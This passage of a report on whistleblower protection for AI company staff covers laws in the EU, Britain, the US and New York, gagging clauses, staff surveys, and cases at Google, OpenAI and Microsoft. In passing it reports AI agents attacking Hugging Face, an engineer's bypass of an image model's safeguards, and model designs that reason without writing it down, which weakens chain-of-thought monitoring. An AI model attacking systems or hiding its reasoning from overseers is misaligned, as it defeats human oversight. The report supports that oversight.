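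She could go straight to the authorities without telling her manager. The Directive protects going public only in narrower cases, for example when the authorities have failed to act within three months or the public interest is in imminent danger. It also protects her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Disclosing two lines of the log that show the test settings would probably meet that condition, but disclosing a copy of every attack the model attempted probably wouldn't. She would still be liable for any crime she committed to obtain the documents.

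### Britain

British law can protect a worker who reports a danger even if no law has been broken. Under the Employment Rights Act, the worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. The Act sets no minimum number of victims. But in *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a case about a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If tribunals read it the same way in safety cases, a report of a one in ten chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital may not be protected, however many patients the attack would harm.

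The Act covers agency workers and many people on work experience, but generally not students on a course that their own university runs. A doctoral student who finds a problem in a company's model could therefore have no protection unless she also works for the company or the university.

In Britain, the safest first step is to consult a lawyer, because telling a lawyer about a concern in order to get legal advice is a protected disclosure. A report to a regulator is protected only if the regulator is on an official list, the matter falls within its remit, and the worker reasonably believes that the allegation is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner, but someone worried about a model's hacking ability has to work out which regulator's remit covers it. A dismissed employee who wants a tribunal to keep her contract running until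 the full hearing has to apply within seven days, which leaves little time to find a lawyer.

### The gap in American federal law

Congress has tended to protect whistleblowers one industry at a time, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains. The law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it mostly protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an OpenAI employee had warned the government before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, it is unclear whether federal or state law would have protected that employee.

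The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would extend the standard to AI staff. As introduced, the bill covers any failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, as well as breaches of federal law and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would protect any current or former paid employee or independent contractor. Contractors were in the bill from the start, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them.

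Under the bill, a researcher who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, which would notify her employer. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill wouldn't require companies to set up an anonymous channel.

The bill would not protect unpaid researchers. Sayidali and colleagues object to this because companies rely on outside testers and can revoke their access when the testers find something inconvenient. A doctoral student who tests a model for her thesis is in that position. Koch's organisation, AIWI, requested similar changes in *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) but wants Congress to pass the bill even without them.

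The bill has plenty of support but has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

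In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500, so the attempt had failed. The defence bill was also unfinished at the start of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described efforts to add chip export controls to it. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, and three of the whistleblower bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so someone could well reintroduce it.

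### New York's call for tips

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged people who know of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can report anonymously through her office's secure portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

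New York's attorney general has invited reports of danger, but the state's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. For conduct before then, Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists a state data security law, a federal computer hacking law and her general civil powers. None of these obviously covers a weak safety test. In November she created a unit to enforce AI safety laws and supply technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). An official who reads a tip about test settings may therefore be able to get expert help.

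Protection from retaliation comes from section 740 of New York's Labor Law, not from the portal. Section 740 covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when no one has broken a law, and it protects many independent contractors. To be protected when reporting to a public body, a person must usually have made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first. There are exceptions, such as when she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't fix the problem. The first-year researcher knows that her manager signed the release report, but not whether the manager noticed the mistake. If she wrote to the attorney general first and her employer identified her, the employer could argue that she should have tried to tell a supervisor.

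### OpenAI's exit agreements

Laws against retaliation matter less if people have promised to say nothing. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested equity.

Vested equity is pay a person has already earned, so this went far beyond keeping a leaver's unvested shares. Piper later reported that OpenAI had given some leavers only a week to decide, and published company documents, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise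 not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

Some of the agreements also required employees to give up the awards that Congress created to encourage reporting, according to KKC's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. KKC is a law firm that represented anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, so it isn't a neutral source. It says some of its clients refused their vested equity to speak freely. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, says the controversy helped persuade lawmakers that AI staff needed a new law.

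Suppose a researcher earns $200,000 a year and receives equity worth $400,000 that vests evenly over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, $150,000 has vested, which is about 39 weeks' pay. An intern usually has no equity to lose, and many companies vest nothing in the first year. The threat of losing equity therefore grows with each year a person stays, as does what she knows.

A company can put pressure on employees who own equity without cancelling it. Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff at private AI companies often depend on sales organised by the company to turn their shares into cash. A critic left out of the next sale might be unable to use her shares to pay her rent. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation, because a court might otherwise treat the value of private shares as too speculative to compensate.

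SB 53 now forbids a developer from entering into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. But a contract could allow those reports and still ban public criticism.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

A similar dispute arose at Google DeepMind in Britain in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, told the BBC on 21 October that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said that it had no exemption for protected disclosures and that he had formally complained about it in September without result.

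Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji of "1984". The published accounts don't give these employees' seniority. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, one employee told the Washington Post that people inside a company are often the public's only source of information about AI's harms.

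On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts. Existing contracts stayed the same, and new hires still can't disparage the company while they work there. The executive's assurance gives departing staff some protection, but a later executive could reverse it, which is why staff wanted Google to amend the contracts.

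Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act makes a contract term void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A Google DeepMind researcher who reported a danger to health and safety to the right recipient could therefore ignore a clause forbidding the report. Section 43J would help much less with Liguori's objection to lawful military contracts, since a moral objection to lawful work may not be a protected disclosure. A first-year researcher reading her contract would see the ban but no mention of the statute that voids part of it.

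### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

One Google DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Intimidation can work even on someone who knows the law. Suppose the researcher with $150,000 in vested equity thinks there is a 20% chance that her company will sue her for speaking out. Defending herself would cost $60,000, and she would have a 5% chance of losing the case and forfeiting the equity. Her expected loss is 0.20 × ($60,000 + 0.05 × $150,000), or $13,500.

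Even if her lawyer were certain that she would win, the figure would fall only to $12,000, or about three weeks' pay, because nearly all of it is the cost of the lawsuit. In the earlier examples of the decision rule, a fix was worth between 3 and 6 weeks' pay to her, so this extra cost could easily determine her decision.

However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in March 2026 that potential whistleblowers may not understand how the law protects them from non-disclosure agreements and may fear the consequences of reporting. The GAO was writing about many industries, and this probably applies even more to someone in her first job who has never negotiated a contract or hired a lawyer.

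Making a clause void therefore does little for a person who is still deciding whether to speak. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule makes it a violation to impose a silencing agreement, even if nobody stays silent because of it. Sayidali and colleagues report that one case under this rule brought an $18 million penalty, and they want Congress to adopt the same approach for AI. Even so, they admit that companies keep writing unenforceable agreements because these still deter people from speaking.

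### When a dangerous decision is lawful

In a variation on the researcher's case, the release report states plainly that the model was tested without tools and with only a few attempts, and the executives read this and release the model anyway. Nobody has misled anyone, but she still thinks the test was far too weak.

In California she would need reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She knows only that the company hasn't found out how dangerous the model is. A weak test is a reason to run a better one, but it doesn't show that the model can do serious harm. She would have the same difficulty in Britain, where her information must tend to show that someone is likely to be endangered. The American bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had responded badly to a substantial and specific danger,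 but she would have trouble saying what the danger was.

She would be better protected in Paris, because the AI Act requires developers to test models properly. Someone who reports poor testing there is reporting a possible breach of the law, even if the model turns out to be safe. The duties a law places on developers may therefore matter as much to safety researchers as its whistleblower provisions. California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks has a similar effect, but each company writes its own framework. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, a researcher will struggle to show that a poor test breached it.

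### How broad protection should be

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to SB 53 because it would protect more people and more kinds of disclosure. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticizes SB 53 but praises it for making companies tell staff about their rights. The main argument for a broad definition of protected disclosures, made in the 2024 open letter, is that the law doesn't yet regulate many AI risks. Federal employees have worked under the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

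A broad definition also spares people from classifying their own concerns. Under SB 53, the researcher's protection could depend on whether her test measured autonomous hacking or help to a human hacker. A senior colleague can pay a lawyer to answer that question, but an intern may give up.

One argument for a narrow definition is that it protects trade secrets, since each additional subject that staff may report gives them another reason to share sensitive documents outside the company. Broad terms can also be uncertain. A researcher can check whether her company published a framework, but if she loses her job for reporting a danger, she may not learn whether it was "substantial" until a judge rules much later.

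Another drawback of a broad law is that it can bring in more unfounded reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a narrow law brings an agency 20 reports a year, of which 10 are sound, and a broad one brings it 100, of which 25 are sound. Under the broad law, the agency would find 15 more problems but would have to examine 80 more reports, just over five for each extra problem. That is worth the extra work if one of the problems is a model that could shut down a hospital. It is harder to justify if the agency has three people who understand AI and they would read the urgent report last.

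The trade secrets argument seems stronger against protecting reports to a wide range of recipients than against protecting reports about a wide range of concerns. A company has much less to fear from a regulator reading two lines of a test log than from a competitor reading them. The federal bill covers many kinds of danger, but it protects reports only to officials, members of Congress and people inside the company. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government.

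## Surveys and interviews: what AI staff say stops them

Laws and company policies help only people who are willing to use them. Several groups have asked software engineers and AI staff what stops them from raising concerns. Only one, AIWI, surveyed staff at frontier companies specifically, and none set out to study junior staff.

### The most recent work

The University of Manchester's announcement *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (September 2026) reports the results of in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily recognised problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said that the engineers worked in organisations where raising concerns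 "costs you professionally". The announcement doesn't give the number of interviewees, their seniority or the questions, so it is hard to tell how many of them held this view. The researchers plan to test the findings in a larger survey.

AIWI began by consulting about 170 AI governance researchers and some company insiders, and then surveyed frontier company staff. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode that came out soon after AIWI launched its campaign to publish company policies in July 2025. AIWI had made a separate survey link for each company, shared the links through its network, and later added a public call for responses. It collected no names. Koch reported that:

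- 55% of respondents worked at a company that says it has an internal whistleblowing policy, but didn't know the policy existed.
- The vast majority had received no training on how to report.
- About half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks.
- More than 90% didn't know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- All of them had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concern or act on it.

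Koch didn't give the number of respondents or their seniority when he presented these figures. The smallest group that could produce 55%, after rounding, is 11 people, with six giving that answer. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points with 100 respondents and about 22 with 20. These margins assume a random sample, which AIWI didn't have.

### Earlier studies

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected 115 survey responses from software engineers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of those respondents. They advertised on Twitter, message boards and the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow, and at a developer meetup. They asked people whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, what they did, and what made it easier or harder to act.

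Nine of the 21 interviewees (43%) held junior posts, though those nine had been coding for 6 to 22 years, including their education. Only one of the 21 worked for a large technology company at the time.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people about the obstacles to putting AI ethics into practice. Most had jobs trying to get technology companies to build AI responsibly. The researchers found them by mapping the field, asking for referrals and following LinkedIn's recommendations. At least three were doctoral students who had worked or interned at such companies, but the paper doesn't break down the sample by seniority.

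*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) studied teams instead of individuals. The researchers recruited 16 people in four existing teams, three at companies and one made up of activists. Two of the 12 company employees had been in their organisation for less than a year. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with an invented technology. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately and asked how the game compared with their usual discussions of AI ethics.

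The best comparison from ordinary workplaces is a set of 40 interviews that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin published in 2003 in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They recruited full-time employees from part-time MBA classes at a large city university and offered them entry in a raffle. They asked whether the employees felt comfortable raising problems with people above them, and asked for details of times when they hadn't. All the employees had been in their jobs for at least six months, but the paper doesn't say how many held junior posts.

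| Source | Who took part | How the researchers found them | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Manchester | AI and software engineers, number not given | Not given | Not given |
| AIWI's first survey, in The Cognitive Revolution | Frontier company staff, number not given | AIWI's network and a public call | Not given |
| Widder and colleagues, on engineers | 115 survey respondents, 21 of them interviewed | Advertisements, mostly online | 9 of 21 interviewees |
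| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly ethics workers | Direct messages and referrals | At least 3 doctoral students |
| Widder and colleagues, on teams | 12 company staff and 4 activists | Existing teams | 2 of 12 company staff in their first year |
| *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* | 40 employees in many industries | MBA classes | Not given |

### Not knowing the channel

AIWI's figure of 55% suggests that many staff at frontier companies never weigh the risks of an internal channel because they don't know it exists. Others know about the policy but not what it allows. Koch said that some people were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board, and that some thought their only option for something important was to go straight to a journalist. A company that doesn't explain its hotline may therefore be pushing staff toward journalists, the route it likes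 least.

Anthropic has published its policy since then, so awareness may have improved. A company could also raise awareness with little effort by explaining the channels to every intern and new employee in their first week.

The other researchers didn't measure awareness of reporting channels, but Ali and colleagues asked about something similar, AI ethics teams. They contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to estimate how common this is, but it is striking that the other five hadn't heard of colleagues who were supposed to advise them.

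Widder and colleagues asked engineers an open question about what had made it harder to act. The answers are likely to miss the lack of a hotline as a deterrent, since someone who has never heard of a hotline probably won't mention not having one.

### Doubt and embarrassment

The studies differ most on whether people trust their own judgement. About half of AIWI's respondents had little confidence in theirs. One, in Koch's paraphrase, worried about "escalating minor issues into major crises". But the Manchester engineers could readily identify ethical risks, and Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers' main difficulty was lacking the power to fix problems they had already spotted.

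Part of the explanation may be that the concerns were different. An engineer can see that a program will deny people insurance. It is harder to judge whether a model could help someone attack a hospital next year, especially for a junior researcher who has seen only one team's results. The methods also differed. Widder and colleagues interviewed people who had already decided that they had an ethical concern, so they would have missed the first-year researcher if she had convinced herself that she must have misread the logs. Doubt therefore seems likely to be an obstacle at frontier companies, even though Koch's figure for it is very rough.

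Embarrassment is harder to separate from other fears. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, the most common reason for silence was fear of being viewed or labelled negatively and damaging valued relationships as a result. That could include both fear of embarrassment in a meeting and fear of missing a promotion years later. The subject people most often avoided was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% of them mentioned. One consultant said nothing about a senior colleague she thought incompetent because she didn't want to seem to be complaining or to hurt his feelings.

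The first-year researcher could easily feel the same way about the manager who signed the release report. A friendly manager might make that feeling worse. Some engineers in Widder and colleagues' study said trust and respect had made it easier to act, but others found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. One said working remotely had helped because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

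### Open reprisal and quieter harm to a career

Some engineers had faced open threats. Widder and colleagues interviewed one who was told to round down the map coordinates of properties, which he thought would wrongly deny people flood insurance. He proposed adding "maybe" as a third answer for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he resigned.

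An interviewee in humanitarian aid received a subtler threat. The director couldn't dismiss them because they were under contract, but said that the sector was small and their career in it was more or less over. Frontier AI is also a small field, and a junior researcher who needs references might take such a remark seriously.

Acting was riskier for people with less to fall back on. Engineers mentioned dependants, medical conditions, the cost of living and US work visas. Savings made it easier to act, as did parents who promised to help with the rent. One engineer had recently received life insurance money after his father's death and no longer needed the pay.

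Koch paraphrased a frontier company employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Koch thought open retaliation was probably common too, but admitted there was very little data on it.

A researcher's career can also suffer without anyone intending to punish them. Ali and colleagues found that companies judged staff on launches and on metrics such as revenue and monthly users, while the value of ethics work was hard to show in numbers. Suppose the first-year researcher spends two weeks tracing how the wrong description got into the release report, and misses a deadline for the next model. Her rating may fall even if her manager is grateful. A rule against retaliation would not help her, because nobody retaliated. The Manchester researchers similarly describe rewards that favour speed over rigour.

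### Expecting nothing to change

All of AIWI's respondents doubted that the government would understand or act on a concern. Koch quoted one who wouldn't try to contact an agency without knowing the right person there. Respondents strongly supported a single dedicated reporting channel. They answered before the European Commission opened its portal and New York's attorney general asked AI workers for tips, so people might answer differently now.

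Inside companies, whether a concern gets fixed seems to depend on how much acting on it would cost the business. Widder and colleagues sorted concerns by scope, from a single bug to a deliberate feature, a whole product, or the organisation's purpose. One engineer reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several well-publicised crane accidents, and the company responded enthusiastically, investigated, and found a data-entry mistake. But an employee of a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the business model because he expected the founders to tell him to leave.

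The researcher's complaint that the release report misdescribes the test is a bit like the crane bug, because the company can correct a paragraph without giving up the product. But her complaint that the test was too weak could delay a release. Ali and colleagues' interviewees met the most resistance when their recommendations threatened a launch date. They also said that teams often consulted them late, when changes were hardest to make.

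Company rules can also make some concerns seem out of bounds. Widder and colleagues concluded from their work on teams that power within a group and ideas about what is in "scope" affect whether people are willing to criticise. They cite earlier research in which staff feared being labelled troublemakers for pressing fairness issues, and in which a checklist could give them a legitimate reason to speak. But concerns missing from a checklist may look illegitimate. Anthropic's channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy might likewise make a junior researcher's concern look illegitimate if the policy doesn't cover it.

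A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that ethical issues rarely came up there because the company was well managed. He had never consulted its fairness team, and academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A director whose staff are afraid to speak will also hear of few problems, so his confidence is weak evidence that there weren't any.

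### How far the studies agree

Staff most consistently cite career harm short of dismissal as a deterrent. It appears in the work by AIWI, the Manchester researchers, Ali and colleagues, and Widder and colleagues, and it overlaps with the most common reason in Milliken's interviews. The belief that raising concerns is futile also comes up repeatedly. The most alarming figure is for staff not knowing the channel, but only AIWI measured this.

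These deterrents can't be ranked more precisely, because no two groups of researchers asked the same question or sorted the answers in the same way. Sorting the answers is difficult even within a single study. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin agreed 99.7% of the time on whether an interviewee had ever felt unable to speak up, but only 82.5% of the time on the reasons.

It is also unclear whether AI staff speak up less than other employees. In Milliken's interviews, about half felt generally comfortable raising concerns with people above them, 23% said they didn't, and 27% would speak only to certain people or about certain issues. An employee of a non-profit said that when there were "holes in the research process", staff generally didn't tell the project directors. None of the published studies of AI staff includes answers to the same general question, so the difference could be large or there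 could be none.

### The evidence on junior staff

Only a few findings concern seniority directly. One engineer in *It's about power* said his seniority, and the number of other projects available, had made it easier to move off work he objected to. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers felt they needed seniority to ask for such a move. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle himself if a problem surfaced around a launch, and thought he had no protection. He said people in that position were often "not senior enough" to make such decisions.

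Ali and colleagues also interviewed a doctoral student who had three bosses during a three-month internship because the company kept reorganising its teams. He couldn't find out what earlier staff knew. An intern in that position who followed the usual advice to talk to her manager might have a different manager before she got an answer.

Widder and colleagues left participant numbers out of their table of interviewees to protect anonymity, so readers can't systematically compare what junior and senior engineers said. That was probably the right decision, but it means readers can't use the sample with the clearest share of junior staff to learn whether their fears differed from those of senior engineers.

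### Who answers and who doesn't

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and at most one in six agreed to an interview. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part wouldn't let the researchers record them. In *Power and Play*, Widder and colleagues likewise report that many teams were reluctant to give them access. The people most constrained by their contracts may therefore be missing from the results. But people with a grievance may be more willing than others to give an hour-long interview.

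These two effects bias the results in opposite directions and can be large. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom (20%) are afraid to raise concerns. If 10% of the staff who are afraid and 5% of the others answer a survey, 20 of the 60 respondents (33%) will be afraid. If the response rates are reversed, 10 of the 90 respondents (11%) will be. The researchers couldn't tell from the number of responses alone which error they had made.

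Who runs a study can also affect the answers. AIWI campaigns for stronger protection and recruited partly through its own contacts, who may be more worried than their colleagues. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch on the podcast, has donated to AIWI and helped it raise money. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had four authors, one of whom worked at Google Research, and this might have made some interviewees more careful. This doesn't mean the findings are wrong, but similar results from a group with no connection to either side would be reassuring.

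Milliken's sample is also biased, because part-time MBA students are probably more ambitious than most employees. *An Exploratory Study* cites earlier findings, though inconsistent ones, that people who hoped for promotion filtered what they told their bosses. The students may therefore be a poor guide to how most employees behave, though perhaps a better guide to how junior AI researchers do.

Fear of retaliation helps explain why staff stay silent, but even a perfect survey of that fear wouldn't measure how often companies retaliate. If 60% of staff expect a report to damage their careers, the share of reports that actually do so could be 5% or 90%, and staff who have stayed silent have never tested their belief.

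### Surveying staff without identifying them

AIWI developed its 2026 survey with Coventry University to give a better picture. It invites employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to answer a five-minute core survey and an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover awareness of possible concerns, how people evaluate concerns, barriers to speaking up, and channels for disclosure. The invitation doesn't mention contractors or doctoral students, so some of the most junior people may not know whether they can take part. AIWI has promised to publish the findings but does not seem to have published any as of early December 2026.

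Anyone running an anonymous survey has to keep out impostors without identifying the real respondents. AIWI recruits through channels that give some indication of where a person works, and asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It then removes responses that contradict themselves. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although elsewhere it promises "no metadata collection". Perhaps the promise covers only data that could identify someone, but the apparent contradiction might still lead a nervous intern to abandon the survey.

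Coventry's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions, so the survey had some outside scrutiny. However, a Coventry scholar, Dimitrios Kafteranis, is listed as a partner in AIWI's campaign to publish company policies. It is unclear whether he worked on the survey.

Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects respondents but makes it harder to learn about junior staff. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees. If 5% work on dangerous-capability tests, 10% of those are in their first year, and 20% of those newcomers hold work visas, only two people fit all three descriptions. A sensible newcomer would skip at least one of the questions, and the researchers could not then count her among the junior staff.

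Randomised response, an old survey technique, could help with the most sensitive questions. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering whether they have kept quiet about a safety concern in the past year. If the coin lands heads, they answer "yes" whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, they answer honestly. An employer who obtained the data couldn't tell whether any particular "yes" was true. If 65% of people answered "yes", about 50 percentage points would come from the coin. The other 15 would come from the half who answered honestly, so the estimated share who had kept quiet would be 15/50, or 30%. The method is less precise than a direct question. With 100 respondents, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points instead of 9. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, so it might be hard to find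 enough junior staff to make up for the lost precision.

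## Case reports: what happened to people who raised concerns

Case reports record what happened to people who spoke up, whereas surveys record what staff expect to happen if they do. Case reports cover only the cases that somebody made public, and the best-known ones in AI mostly involve people with more standing than a first-year researcher. They show how employers have responded, but not how often employers respond that way.

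### Timnit Gebru at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 and already had a public reputation, so she was not a junior researcher. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she co-wrote, argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudice from the text they learn from. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

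Gebru raised objections with her managers and asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's diversity efforts and its treatment of the paper. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that her email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

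Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. They also disagree about the paper, which Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff ignored relevant work and was submitted without enough time for review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts her departure had raised among staff and promised a review. In February 2021 Google announced changes to how it handles some departures, but it didn't publish the review's findings. That month it also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for moving company files outside its systems.

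A hotline could hardly have settled this dispute over whether a company may stop its own researchers from publishing criticism. The paper came out in 2021 with a note that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names. Losing credit for a paper that became famous could seriously hurt a junior co-author's chances when she applies for her next job.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

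Leopold Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear at the time what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

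Leopold Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its secrets. He wrote a memo about this for colleagues and later, after a security incident, sent it to members of the board. By his account, the company's HR department gave him a warning for sending it to the board.

OpenAI then searched Aschenbrenner's communications. He says the leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that the company also objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that he expected the most advanced AI to become a government project. Aschenbrenner says such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and several dozen former colleagues backed him up.

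The main dispute is about the memo. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI has said his security concerns didn't lead to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner had few confidential alternatives. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI's inquiry into Sam Altman, which ended in March 2024, gave employees no confidential way to share information with investigators. OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April, the month it fired Aschenbrenner. The line might have hidden his name, but probably not for long, since he had already sent the memo to colleagues.

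### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering manager who had worked at Microsoft for about six years. He didn't work on Copilot Designer, the image generator he later criticised, but tested it in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported a way to bypass the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model that Copilot Designer used.

Microsoft told him to take the problem to OpenAI. He did, got no answer, and published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to suspend the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he complied. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, complaining that the product made violent and sexual images even from harmless requests.

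Jones was still at Microsoft when he wrote the March letters. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies, and within days of the letters it blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. The original flaw remains in dispute, since both companies said his technique hadn't got past their safety systems.

The changes came after about three months of complaints and only a few days of heavy press coverage. Microsoft may have been working on them already, but its staff could easily conclude that publicity works better than internal reporting. Jones also didn't have to disclose any internal documents, because anyone could type his prompts into a public product and see the result. The first-year researcher lacks that advantage because her evidence is in logs that only four people know about.

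### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They were young but influential for their age. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, on reading the notes that AI models write while they reason. These notes, called a chain of thought, can reveal that a model intends to misbehave. Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

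They were mainly concerned that new model designs would do more reasoning without writing it down. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, describes a change at OpenAI that lets a model think for longer before it produces each piece of its chain of thought. This seems to make models more capable, but it may leave their overseers with less to read.

The three used ordinary and fairly open channels. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the new designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI messaging channel that included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar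 proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI allowed him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

Meanwhile OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR brought in Greenblatt to help with the logs. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. He wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

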